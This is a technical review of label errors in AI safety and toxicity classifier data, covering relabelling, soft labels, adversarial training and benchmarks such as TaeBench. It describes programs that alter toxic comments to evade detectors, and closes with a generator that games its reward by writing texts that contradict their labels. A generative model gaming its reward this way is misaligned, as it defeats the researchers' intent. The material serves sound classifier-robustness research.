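*GLiGuard* did not test on ToxicChat, but it reports that some labels among its classifier's mistakes looked wrong, in both directions. One benchmark labels as safe a plan to hide in a bathroom and take everything after closing time, while another labels a story about falling off a bicycle as unsafe. The paper also describes fragments that nobody could classify without context, such as "Yes, that is the one." Whoever labelled them had apparently seen the whole conversation.

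The paper gives no count of these cases, and the researchers had a reason to find fault with labels that made their classifier look worse. They also read only its mistakes, so they would have missed wrong labels that the classifier reproduced. Still, the examples are convincing enough to suggest that teams should read some of a classifier's errors before trying to train them away.

### Removing, relabelling or keeping

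The right response depends mainly on why the label is in dispute and on whether a person has read the example.

#### Relabelling

If a reviewer is sure that a label is wrong under the policy, correcting it is better than removing the example. Correction keeps the text in the training data, and classifiers often get wrong the same texts that people mislabel. Correction also makes sense when a label follows a different policy from the team's, provided the team applies its own policy to the whole dataset. If it changes only the flagged examples, similar texts will end up with different labels.

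Automatically relabelling flagged examples in a two-class dataset improves it only if more than half of the flags are correct, because changing a label fixes it if it was wrong and spoils it if it was right. In the check by Zhu and colleagues, reversing all 1,000 flagged toxicity labels would have corrected 415 and spoiled 585. Some of those 585 could reflect different labelling standards, but the result is still a strong argument against changing labels based on one automatic check.

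In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a large relabelling project that combined public and private datasets covering toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions. Their manual checks suggested that many of the original labels depended on keywords and ignored context. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each example, write an explanation and propose a label. They then read samples of the changes and revised the process several times.

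The model changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from "failed" (a violation) to "passed" and only 341 the other way. It changed between a third and a half of all the "failed" labels, depending on whether the paper's published totals come from before or after these changes.

Avinash and colleagues think this corrects many false alarms, which is plausible if the labels came from keywords. But a model that often misses subtle harm would produce the same pattern. Avinash and colleagues do not report what share of the changes the human checks confirmed, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern each explanation accounts for. The 48,218 labels also include those for the test data, so a classifier that learned the language model's mistakes could be scored as correct for repeating them.

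Avinash and colleagues were more careful with images. They allowed changes from "passed" to "failed" but kept every existing "failed" label, although the model's output conflicted with 2,104 of them. This leaves some false alarms in the data but prevents correctly labelled harmful images from being changed to "passed".

#### Removing

Removal is the right choice for texts that nobody can label, such as fragments without context, garbled output and refusals in generated data. It is also reasonable for suspect examples of a common type, because losing a few correct ones does little damage. For example, removing 80 of 8,000 ordinary safe questions won't noticeably affect a classifier's performance.

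The harmful class usually has fewer correctly labelled examples to lose. In the earlier example of a dataset with 10,000 messages, 800 have a correct harmful label and 8,550 have a correct safe one. The neighbour method flags 450 harmful labels and 200 safe ones. If 60% of the flags in each group are right, removing every flagged example deletes 180 correct harmful labels, more than a fifth of the total, and 80 correct safe labels, less than 1% of the total. If a team has time to read only some of the flagged examples, it should usually start with those labelled harmful.

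#### Down-weighting and soft labels

Down-weighting keeps a suspect example but multiplies its loss by a number below 1, so it has less influence on training. It suits large groups of flagged examples that nobody has time to read. If about 60% of the flags are right, a weight of 0.4 is a sensible starting point. Wrong labels then do less damage, and the classifier can still learn from correctly labeled examples of rare harms.

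A soft label replaces "harmful" with probabilities, such as 70% harmful and 30% safe. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the loss for this label is −0.7 log(p) − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = 0.7. A harmful label down-weighted to 0.4 still pushes p towards 1, only more weakly. Soft labels therefore suit examples on which people reasonably disagree, because the classifier should be uncertain about them.

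The simplest soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network to weight each annotator, with weights that could differ from text to text. Each text in their combined data had labels from three people and three language models. Suppose two annotators call a text toxic and the other four call it non-toxic. A majority vote would label it non-toxic, but if the first two have weights of 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each, the text gets a soft label of 60% toxic.

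Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the classifier on the current soft labels. The second adjusts the annotators' weights to improve the classifier on a small set with trusted labels, focusing on the group of examples where it performs worst. Cheng and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods, both on average and for the worst group.

The method can choose a minority label when it is correct, but it does not preserve disagreement for its own sake. It assumes that every text has one correct label and that at least one annotator chose it. The people who label the trusted set decide which labels count as correct.

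#### Keeping

Hard examples with correct labels should stay in the data at full weight. It helps to record that a person has checked them, because the next round of cleaning will probably flag them again.

### Sending only some examples to people

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* describes a way to choose which conversations people should read. A language model small enough to run locally labels each conversation and, in the same step, scores it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as personal hostility, escalation and signs that an argument has been resolved. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses those scores to predict whether the model's label is wrong. It was trained on the 898 conversations with human labels.

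In cross-validation, the forest flagged 80 of the 898 conversations for review and caught 69% of the wrong labels. It relied mostly on escalation, subtle criticism and hostility towards code or processes. Open hostility towards a person mattered little, probably because the language model already labelled those conversations correctly.

The system selected 1,874 of the roughly 125,000 conversations in the main collection for review, or about 1.5%. Only 169 of those selected (9%) had wrong labels, compared with 68% in cross-validation. One likely reason is that toxic conversations, which cause most of the confusion, are much rarer in the main collection.

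People checked 5,000 of the roughly 123,000 unselected conversations and found 11 errors. If the sample was representative, roughly 270 errors remained, more than the 169 that people had corrected. Reviewers would then have found about 38% of all the errors. Because this estimate is based on only 11 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half.

The labels are still mostly correct, since 11 errors in 5,000 is a rate of only 0.22%. But the remaining errors, like most of the corrected ones, may be toxic conversations that the model missed. Without the extra sample, the researchers would have had only the cross-validation result, which suggests that review catches 69% of errors. Other teams should also check some unflagged examples, with extra ones from rare categories, because a random sample of 5,000 may contain almost no examples from those categories.

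### Losing dialects, minority judgements and rare harms

Cleaning can remove correct labels from the groups that have the fewest of them. Suppose most annotators don't know a dialect and label friendly teasing in it as toxic, but one who knows the dialect labels one such comment non-toxic. If seven of that comment's ten nearest neighbours are in the same dialect and have the mistaken label, the neighbour method flags the correct label. Confident learning may flag it too, because its classifier has learned from the same mistakes to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity.

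Filtering alone does not seem to solve this problem. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that several automatic methods, including ones that filter the training data, did little to stop classifiers from associating African American English with toxicity. Correcting labels with the dialect in mind weakened the association, but this was only a proof of concept.

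The best reply to the worry about cleaning is that leaving the labels alone would also preserve the bias. If keyword labels wrongly mark a community's ordinary speech as abusive, correcting them helps that community. This is a good reason to have people who know the dialect relabel the examples, but not to remove examples automatically, which may delete the few correctly labelled ones and keep the mislabelled ones.

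If one annotator in five recognizes a coded insult because it targets their own group, a majority vote erases the only correct answer. The 30% cut-off that Zhu and colleagues used for Civil Comments lets a large enough minority get a comment labelled toxic, whether or not this was intended. A later reviewer who asks whether most people would call a comment toxic will see many of the resulting labels as errors. Keeping each annotator's answer, not just the final label, lets a team notice when disagreement follows group lines.

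Cleaning can remove a large share of the examples of a rare harm while barely shrinking the dataset. If it deletes 20 of the 40 requests about stalking in a dataset of 10,000, it removes only 0.2% of the data but half of the stalking examples. A team should count removals and label changes separately for each type of harm and, where it can identify them, for each dialect. If any group loses a much larger share of its examples than the rest, someone should read that group's removed examples before the classifier trains on the cleaned data.

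## Why adversarial training is sensitive to wrong labels

Adversarial training concentrates on examples with high loss. Wrong labels cause high loss too, so a search for the classifier's mistakes will also collect examples that annotators mislabeled.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 training examples have wrong labels, an error rate of 3%. A team picks the 1,000 examples with the highest loss and emphasizes them in the next round of training. If these include 240 of the 300 mislabelled examples, their error rate is 24%. The team might then write five variations on each of the 1,000 examples and give each variation the original's label. That adds 5,000 examples, 1,200 of them with wrong labels, and raises the error rate of the whole dataset to 10%.

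The variations can also turn an isolated mistake into a pattern. If an annotator labelled "My dog drank antifreeze. How much is dangerous?" as harmful, five reworded versions give the classifier much stronger evidence that worried pet owners are making harmful requests. As with copied texts, the neighbour method is then less likely to find the mistake.

### Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

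Even ordinary training gives extra influence to wrong labels, because the classifier tends to give them a low probability. With the usual loss, each example pushes the classifier's output towards the recorded label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for that label. An example with p = 0.02 therefore pushes almost ten times as hard as one with p = 0.9. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes loss functions that cancel or reverse the push when p is very low. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it could also stop a classifier from learning to recognise a well-disguised harmful request.

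Selecting examples by their loss makes the problem worse. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, gave 10% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and trained classifiers on a quarter of the data. Training on a random quarter gave 81.8% accuracy, while training on the quarter where a model's predictions were furthest from the recorded labels gave 27.5%. At most 40% of that quarter can have had wrong labels, so some of the damage probably came from leaving out the easy examples. A team that adds hard examples to its full dataset should see a smaller effect.

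The paper also proves that a score can be too good at finding wrong labels to be useful for selecting training examples. Let A be the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random correct one, and let α be the share of the data the team keeps. If A is at least 1 − α(1 − α), the highest-scoring examples contain at least as many errors as a random selection of the same size. If the team keeps a quarter of the data, this threshold is 0.8125. High loss is therefore a reasonable way to choose examples for people to check, but training on those examples unchecked is risky.

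Horváth and colleagues propose a score that separates the two groups better. They train three models briefly from different starting points and rank all examples by loss under each model, scaling the ranks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A mislabelled example tends to be hard for every model, with ranks such as 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. A correctly labelled example near the boundary between classes might have ranks of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, because the boundary falls in a slightly different place for each model. An example with average rank r scores r(1 − r), so the mislabelled example scores 0.03 and the borderline one 0.23. Very easy examples also score close to 0.

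In every test with added label errors, keeping the quarter with the highest scores beat keeping a random quarter, by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points. But the score relies on correctly labelled hard examples being hard for only some models. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained two networks from different starting points and ranked the training images by each network's loss. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, so mostly the same images were hard for both. Every model could likewise miss requests that use an unusual disguise, and those requests would then score like wrongly labelled examples.

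Another option is to watch how predictions change during training. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), some correctly labelled images have losses as high as mislabelled ones early in training, but the model's confidence follows a different trend for the two groups. The paper's method recovered correctly labelled images that a simple loss cut-off had rejected.

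### Labels inherited by altered texts

Adversarial training can also create wrong labels in a dataset that had none. Many attacks start with a correctly labelled text and make small changes until the classifier gets it wrong. The new text keeps the old label, on the assumption that the meaning has not changed.

This assumption is doubtful because a program searching for a "benign" prediction on a toxic comment can succeed by removing the toxicity as well as by hiding it. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov et al., 2025), a study of altered toxic comments, gives an example in which a program replaced the insulting words in a comment with neutral and complimentary ones. The result reads as mild praise but keeps the original label, "toxic". The classifier was right to call it benign, and training on it with that label would teach the classifier to flag compliments.

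People often disagree with the label an altered text inherits from its original. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the recorded label to 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the altered ones. If each alteration either preserved or reversed a text's apparent sentiment, this drop would mean that about 22% of the texts were reversed. If the alterations instead made some texts so unclear that people had to guess, about 44% would have become unclear. Results varied widely across the nine attack methods. For four of them, results on the altered texts did not differ significantly from those on the originals, while for two others people did little better than chance.

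*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked people whether replacing one word with another kept the meaning. For every attack in the study, they tended to disagree that it did, whether they saw only the two words or also the surrounding text. But a replacement can change the meaning without changing the text's label, so this result does not directly estimate how many labels are wrong.

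### The argument that adversarial training creates label noise

Much of the research on inherited labels tries to explain robust overfitting. During adversarial training, a classifier's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on altered inputs, often rises and then falls on new examples, even though it keeps rising on the training examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on four image datasets. They also found that stopping training at the right time matched the gains from almost all the more complicated methods that researchers had recently proposed.

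Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that inherited labels are the cause. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many inputs do not have a single certain label. Each has a true label distribution, such as 95% toxic and 5% non-toxic.
2. An adversarial alteration lowers the classifier's probability for the recorded label. If the classifier's probabilities are roughly right, it also lowers the true probability of that label.
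3. The altered input keeps the original label, as if nothing had changed.
4. The recorded labels therefore no longer match the true distribution, and this mismatch is label noise.

Suppose 100 comments are all certainly toxic, and an alteration leaves each with a 90% chance of being toxic. About 10 of the altered comments would then be non-toxic. Copying the old labels would still label all 100 as toxic, so about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

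For an idealized attacker who knows the true label distribution, the paper proves a lower bound on the share of wrong labels:

noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σ/L) − (ε²/4)σ′ − s

Here ε is the largest alteration allowed, and q is the average true probability of the recorded labels before any alteration. σ, σ′ and L describe how quickly the label probabilities change as the input changes, and s is a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. When alterations are small enough for the first term to dominate, the bound rises with larger alterations and more ambiguous data. If every original label is certain, q = 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. A second version of the bound, for attackers who rely on a real classifier, adds terms for that classifier's errors.

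This definition of noise is broader than label error. If a comment has a 90% chance of being toxic, "toxic" is still the best single label, and a reviewer would have no reason to change it. But training on that label pushes the classifier towards complete certainty. Dong, Xu and colleagues make a similar argument and say they are not claiming that the dataset's own labels are wrong. Soft labels are a better remedy for this kind of noise than corrections. If a text is no longer toxic, the team should correct the label or remove the text.

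#### Evidence and other explanations

Dong, Liu and Shang tested the argument on CIFAR-10. They altered the training images once, kept the labels, and then trained on the result in the ordinary way. Accuracy on similarly altered test images again rose and then fell. When they added random noise to the images instead, accuracy did not fall, even with enough noise to make the task about as difficult. This suggests that the problem is specific to alterations aimed at changing the prediction.

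Two predictions of the formula also held. Overfitting disappeared when the alterations were small, and nearly disappeared when the training images had the labels that models could predict most easily. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly reports that training on the better half of the data caused almost no robust overfitting, while removing images at random did not help. However, the researchers measured quality by how easily models could predict the recorded labels, so the better half was also the easier half. These experiments therefore cannot show whether ambiguity or difficulty caused the overfitting.

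Softening the labels also helped. The researchers trained one model adversarially, then made new labels by mixing its predictions with a smaller share of the original labels. With the original labels, robust accuracy peaked at 47.4% and ended at 41.4%. With the softened labels, it peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%, with almost the same final clean accuracy. This fits the theory, but softer labels also limit overconfidence for reasons unrelated to label noise.

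Inherited labels are probably one of several causes of overfitting. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) examines low-loss examples as well as high-loss ones, since examples that are too easy for the strength of the attack might also contribute.

### Memorizing hard examples

A large network can memorize altered images even with completely random labels, as Dong, Xu and colleagues showed with one of two standard methods of adversarial training. With the other, training failed to converge. They suggest that robust overfitting begins when a network has learned the easier images and starts to memorize the labels of the hard ones. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10. The first two columns give robust accuracy at its best point and at the end of training, in percent:

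| Method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 47.7 | 41.8 | 84.8 |
| Labels softened equally for all examples | 49.0 | 44.4 | 85.2 |
| Two models select low-loss examples for each other | 49.6 | 48.5 | 82.2 |
| Predictions kept close to their earlier average | 50.6 | 49.6 | 82.8 |

The method in the third row is a form of data cleaning. It prevented most of the overfitting but did slightly worse than the last method, which uses every example and only discourages overconfident predictions. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data lost in cleaning.

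#### Limiting the influence of hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that hard images contributed little to robustness. When they removed the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. When they removed the easiest 10,000 instead, robust accuracy fell to 49.7%.

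The hard images were still informative in ordinary training. A network trained only on the hardest 10,000 reached a clean accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as one trained on the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the hard images gave a clean accuracy of 19.9% and a robust accuracy of 8.7%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the labels of the hardest 5,000 images with random ones. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy hardly changed. When they did the same to the easiest 5,000, both fell. This suggests that correcting labels on the hardest examples may do little for robustness, because a network can only memorize those examples. Wrong labels on otherwise easy examples do more damage. These errors, such as an ordinary question about a sick pet labelled harmful, are also the easiest for a neighbour vote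 to find.

Removing hard examples requires a cut-off, and the best cut-off changed with the strength of the attack. The paper therefore recommends softening each label according to the example's difficulty. If d is the difficulty, from 0 for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest, the recorded label gets a probability of

1 − (1 − λ)d

where λ is the probability for the hardest example. With λ = 0.7, an example of middling difficulty gets a label of 85% harmful and 15% safe. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy to 54.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.1%. Softening all labels by the same average amount gave only 52.0%, so the improvement depended on which labels were softened.

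For a safety classifier, the hardest examples include disguised requests and rare harms, so softening their labels makes the classifier less certain about the messages that attackers are most likely to use. This method is more suitable for high-loss examples that nobody has checked.

#### How far robust training resists wrong labels

However, some evidence suggests that adversarial training can stop a network from memorizing some wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training fitted every label. A network with adversarial training misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

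But the network memorized most of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 15% is 9,000. About a tenth of the random labels would have been right by chance, which leaves roughly 8,100 wrong ones. If the network failed to fit only 994 of these, it had fitted nearly 90% of them.

Fitting wrong labels hurts robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. If 3% of labels are wrong at random, a group of 100 similar messages has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. A classifier that fits every label then misclassifies the mislabeled message, and an attacker can exploit this by rewording another message until it is close enough to that one. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for data where each group belongs to a single class. In their experiments, more wrong labels sharply increased errors on altered images, sometimes while errors on ordinary images stayed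 close to zero.

Robust training also failed to fit some correctly labelled images that looked unlike the rest of their class. The paper concludes that robust training could not distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. If this carries over to text, adversarial training would somewhat protect a classifier from isolated label errors, but partly by making it worse at recognizing rare harms.

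### What carries over from images to text

Most of this evidence comes from images. In the standard tests on CIFAR-10, an attack can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a person would almost always give the altered image the same label. Text has no equivalent limit, because changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The labels that altered examples inherit from the originals are therefore probably wrong more often in text, and more seriously wrong. Having only two classes may add to the damage, because every mislabelled safe message is labelled harmful, whereas random errors in CIFAR-10 are spread over nine wrong classes.

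Robust overfitting may be less of a problem for text classifiers, because developers typically fine-tune a pretrained model for only a few passes through the data, which leaves less time for memorization. The image networks were trained from scratch, often for 100 or 200 passes, and overfitting usually started around halfway. However, the basic conflict does not depend on training time, because a mislabelled message has high loss as soon as the classifier predicts the correct label.

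Experiments on toxic text have given mixed results. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports training two language models on three parts ordinary text to one part altered text. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, accuracy on altered texts rose by 45 and 59 percentage points. On Jigsaw, accuracy on ordinary comments fell by 6 and 11 points. Wrong inherited labels could explain a fall like this, but the researchers did not vary the labels. They attribute the difference between the datasets to where the vulnerable components were in the models.

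*DINA* (Chuang, Huang and Li, 2025) combines label cleaning with adversarial training to detect spam and abuse in Chinese game chat. The company's annotators had labelled 394,681 training messages, and the paper reports that some deliberately chose wrong labels because they feared losing their jobs to the software. The method first trains several models on parts of the data and combines their votes to relabel messages. It then trains the main model with a technique that stops relying on the labels of high-loss messages, and applies adversarial training last.

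On 1,000 messages labelled by two experts, the new classifier was 90.3% accurate, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary classifier. When a program replaced words to mislead the classifiers, the new one was 86.2% accurate and the ordinary one 79.8%. The gain was slightly smaller under attack (6.4 points) than without it (6.8 points), so much of the improvement under this attack may have come from the better labels. The new classifier was clearly more robust to random word replacements, which lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary one. The main results compare only the full method with the ordinary classifier, so they do not show how much each part contributed or whether cleaning first made adversarial training work better.

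### TaeBench: a controlled test on toxic comments

*TaeBench* comes closer to isolating the effect of inherited labels. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, who work at Amazon, ran 25 attack programs against three toxicity classifiers. The programs started with toxic comments from Jigsaw and a collection of offensive tweets, and made small changes to letters or words until a classifier called the text benign. The team then passed the results through four filters. People judged about 200 texts at each stage:

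| Stage | Texts left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Bad grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Of the unfiltered texts, 11.5% were no longer toxic and therefore had the wrong label. The filters reduced this share to 5.8%, but with samples of 200, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11 percentage points.

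Only the last filter made a noticeable difference to toxicity. It kept a text if both a language model acting as judge and a classifier fine-tuned on human labels called it toxic. Requiring agreement was strict, because the judge was right only 76% of the time. Rough estimates from the percentages in the table suggest that the filter removed about 33,000 non-toxic texts and 104,000 toxic ones, so about three-quarters of the texts it removed had correct labels. The toxic texts that a judge or a classifier misses are also likely to be the subtle ones that would be most useful for training.

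#### Results with and without filtering

The team trained two detectors, DistilBERT, a small encoder, and detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier. Each trained on about 1.48 million ordinary Jigsaw comments, first alone and then with altered texts. The unfiltered and filtered sets were the same size, about 198,000 texts. "Missed" is the share of altered toxic texts in the test set that the detector called benign, and "false alarms" is the share of altered harmless texts that it called toxic. The last column gives F1 on ordinary comments:

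| Detector and added training data | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, none | 75.0% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| DistilBERT, unfiltered | 16.6% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT, filtered | 14.6% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| detoxify, none | 54.3% | 1.6% | 84.0% |
| detoxify, unfiltered | 22.9% | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| detoxify, filtered | 23.3% | 23.0% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement, and filtering added little. Training on unfiltered texts cut DistilBERT's miss rate by 58 percentage points, and filtering cut it by another 2. Detoxify's miss rate was slightly higher with filtered texts than with unfiltered ones. Filtering did recover about half of the F1 that DistilBERT lost on ordinary comments, which may be its clearest benefit. The team does not report how much scores varied between training runs, so differences of one or two points could be due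 to chance.

The effect was small partly because filtering removed few wrong labels relative to the size of the training data. If the human checks apply to these texts, filtering reduced the number of wrong labels from about 23,000 to about 12,000, or from about 1.4% to 0.7% of all the training data, including the ordinary comments. Filtering could help more in a project that trains mainly on altered texts or uses attacks that destroy the meaning more often. Filtering also removed duplicates and unnatural texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing wrong labels.

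Another limitation is that the test set had passed through the same filters. This favours detectors trained on filtered texts and leaves out many of the subtle cases that the judge or classifier missed. If about 6% of the test texts were not really toxic, even a perfect detector would have a miss rate of about 6%. The test texts also came from the same 25 attack programs as the training texts, so the results do not measure how well the detectors would handle a new kind of attack.

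#### False alarms

Adversarial training made both detectors much more likely to flag altered harmless texts, and filtering barely helped. All the added texts were labelled toxic, so a detector could learn to treat odd wording itself as a sign of toxicity. The team then added altered harmless comments, repeating them until there were as many as altered toxic ones. This balancing reduced false alarms much more than filtering had, to 53.0% for DistilBERT and 4.0% for detoxify. The miss rates stayed close to those with unfiltered texts, at 16.3% and 22.9%.

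However, the false-alarm rates for detoxify are uncertain. The paper says they come from the Jigsaw part of the test set, which has 1,575 altered harmless comments. But no whole number out of 1,575 gives the exact rate for the balanced data, 3.97%. That rate does match 5 out of 126, and the benchmark has 126 altered harmless tweets. If the rates come from those tweets, the difference between 23.8% and 23.0% is one tweet.

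#### What the test says about embeddings

The filters were a duplicate check, a grammar checker, a language-model judge and trained classifiers, none of which compared embeddings. The team also left the labels of the original Jigsaw comments unchanged, so the experiment tested only the labels of the altered texts, not the annotators' mistakes.

About 90% of the unfiltered texts came from attack programs that rejected a change if it moved the text's sentence embedding too far from the original's. At least some of those texts were still no longer toxic, because the non-toxic texts outnumbered all the texts from the other programs. A filter that keeps altered texts with embeddings close to the originals' would therefore let some wrong labels through, since the alterations had already passed a similar test.

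## Generating new hard examples from the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes show which examples to add to its training data. Researchers first collected such examples by asking people to write messages that would fool a classifier, retraining it on the ones that did, and asking people to try again.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed this cycle from contests in writing secure software. Crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that they hoped a classifier would mark as safe. They could score up to five points, with two tries for each point. Over three rounds of 1,000 messages, their average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. On test messages written to fool classifiers, a classifier trained on these ordinary messages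 had an F1 of 41.8%, and one trained on the adversarial messages had an F1 of 67.6%.

The new classifier also raised more false alarms. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. One likely cause is that workers tried to fool the classifier only with offensive messages, while the safe examples came from friendly practice conversations. After training, Dinan and colleagues adjusted the classifier's bias on validation data, which works like moving the threshold, but a threshold that suits adversarial messages may not suit Wikipedia comments.

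In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had twenty trained annotators write 41,255 hateful and harmless texts over four rounds. From the second round on, half of the texts were small edits that reversed the label of another text, for example by replacing a minority group with the local council. The share of texts that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% to 27.7%. Some of that fall may come from the edits, because annotators made them without seeing the classifier's predictions. But the classifier's accuracy on a separate set of test cases also rose, from 60% to 95%.

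To check the labels, Vidgen and colleagues had a second annotator review every text in the first round. Experts then reviewed the 1,011 texts marked as incorrect and discarded 385. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original text that had fooled the classifier. They agreed less as the texts became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth.

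*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to people provoking a chatbot into unsafe replies, again with three other annotators verifying the labels. Writing and checking examples by hand like this takes months. A language model can write 10,000 examples automatically, but their labels are less reliable.

### Training a generator on hard examples

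Ilin and colleagues at Apple automated the cycle in five steps:

1. Train a classifier with 300 million parameters on cleaned data from ToxicChat, WildGuardMix and SALAD-Bench, another safety dataset.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on every training example and drop the 20% with the highest loss, since many of these may have wrong labels.
3. From the rest, keep the examples with above-average loss.
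4. Fine-tune a generator with 7 billion parameters on those examples and have it write 10,000 new ones.
5. Train the classifier further on the new examples.

The 20% in step 2 is a rule of thumb. If 6% of the labels were wrong and all of them fell in the top 20%, 70% of the dropped examples would still have correct labels. The classifier has already trained on these examples, so dropping them affects only the generator, which won't learn to imitate the correctly labeled examples that the classifier gets most wrong.

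Step 3 is ambiguous because the paper refers only to the dataset's average loss, which could include or exclude the dropped examples. Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2 and 3. Dropping the top two leaves an average of 0.18, so the generator trains on the three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. But the average of all ten is 0.64, and none of the remaining eight exceeds it. The average of the remaining examples is therefore the better choice for anyone copying the method.

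The generator receives one of two instructions, either to write a query with unsafe content or to write a prompt that sounds as if a person wrote it. The second instruction comes with a system message that calls for safe and respectful output. Each new text takes its label from the instruction used to generate it.

### Better ranking and a lower F1

The table shows the results on ToxicChat. The last two rows use a variant that rewards the generator for the classifier's loss:

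| Training | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus examples from the rewarded generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round with rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned generator improved the classifier's ranking of messages, as measured by AUPR, but F1 fell by 0.11. This could have happened if the new examples made the classifier give every message a higher harm score. It would then flag more messages at the old threshold, even though it ranked them better.

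Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages, of which 127 are harmful, about the same share as in ToxicChat's usual test set. The old classifier flags 132 messages, of which 89 are harmful, for an F1 of 0.69. The new one flags 240, of which 105 are harmful, for an F1 of 0.57. It finds 16 more harmful messages but also raises 92 more false alarms. Raising its threshold would remove many of the false alarms, and if it ranks messages better than the old classifier, it might well end up with a higher F1.

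The other test sets fit this explanation. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100%, and the rise in F1 from 0.839 to 0.874 means recall rose from 72% to 78%. On WildGuardMix, AUPR barely changed (0.913 to 0.914) but F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.848, so the new operating point seems to have helped there. Ilin and colleagues could have settled the question with little extra work by reporting F1 at other thresholds, but they do not.

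In the last row of the table, after the second round with rewards, AUPR was lower than before training on any generated examples. AUPR doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so the classifier had become worse at telling harmful messages from safe ones.

The experiment also lacks a control with 10,000 examples from the same generator without fine-tuning. Earlier in the same project, 100,000 examples from an ordinary generator raised AUPR on ToxicChat by more than 0.2, though from a much lower starting point. Some of the gain from the fine-tuned generator may therefore come from having more text, whether or not the text imitates hard examples.

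### Rewarding the generator for the classifier's loss

The variant uses reinforcement learning. The generator writes a batch of texts, and each text's reward is the classifier's loss on it. A method called GRPO then subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

R = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If four texts have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.3, their scores are −0.65, −0.65, −0.43 and 1.73. Training makes the generator more likely to produce the fourth text and less likely to produce the others, with a penalty if it moves too far from its previous version.

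The researchers wanted the generator to write correctly labelled texts that confuse the classifier, but it learned to get the reward more easily by writing texts that contradicted their labels. Suppose it is asked for a safe request and writes a blatantly harmful one. The classifier correctly gives "safe" a probability of 2%, so the loss is −log(0.02) = 3.9. A safe request that looks like a jailbreak attempt might get a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.2. The generator's reward is this loss, so the mislabelled text gets about three times the reward of the kind of text the researchers wanted. A better classifier would make the problem worse, because its loss on the mislabelled text would be even higher.

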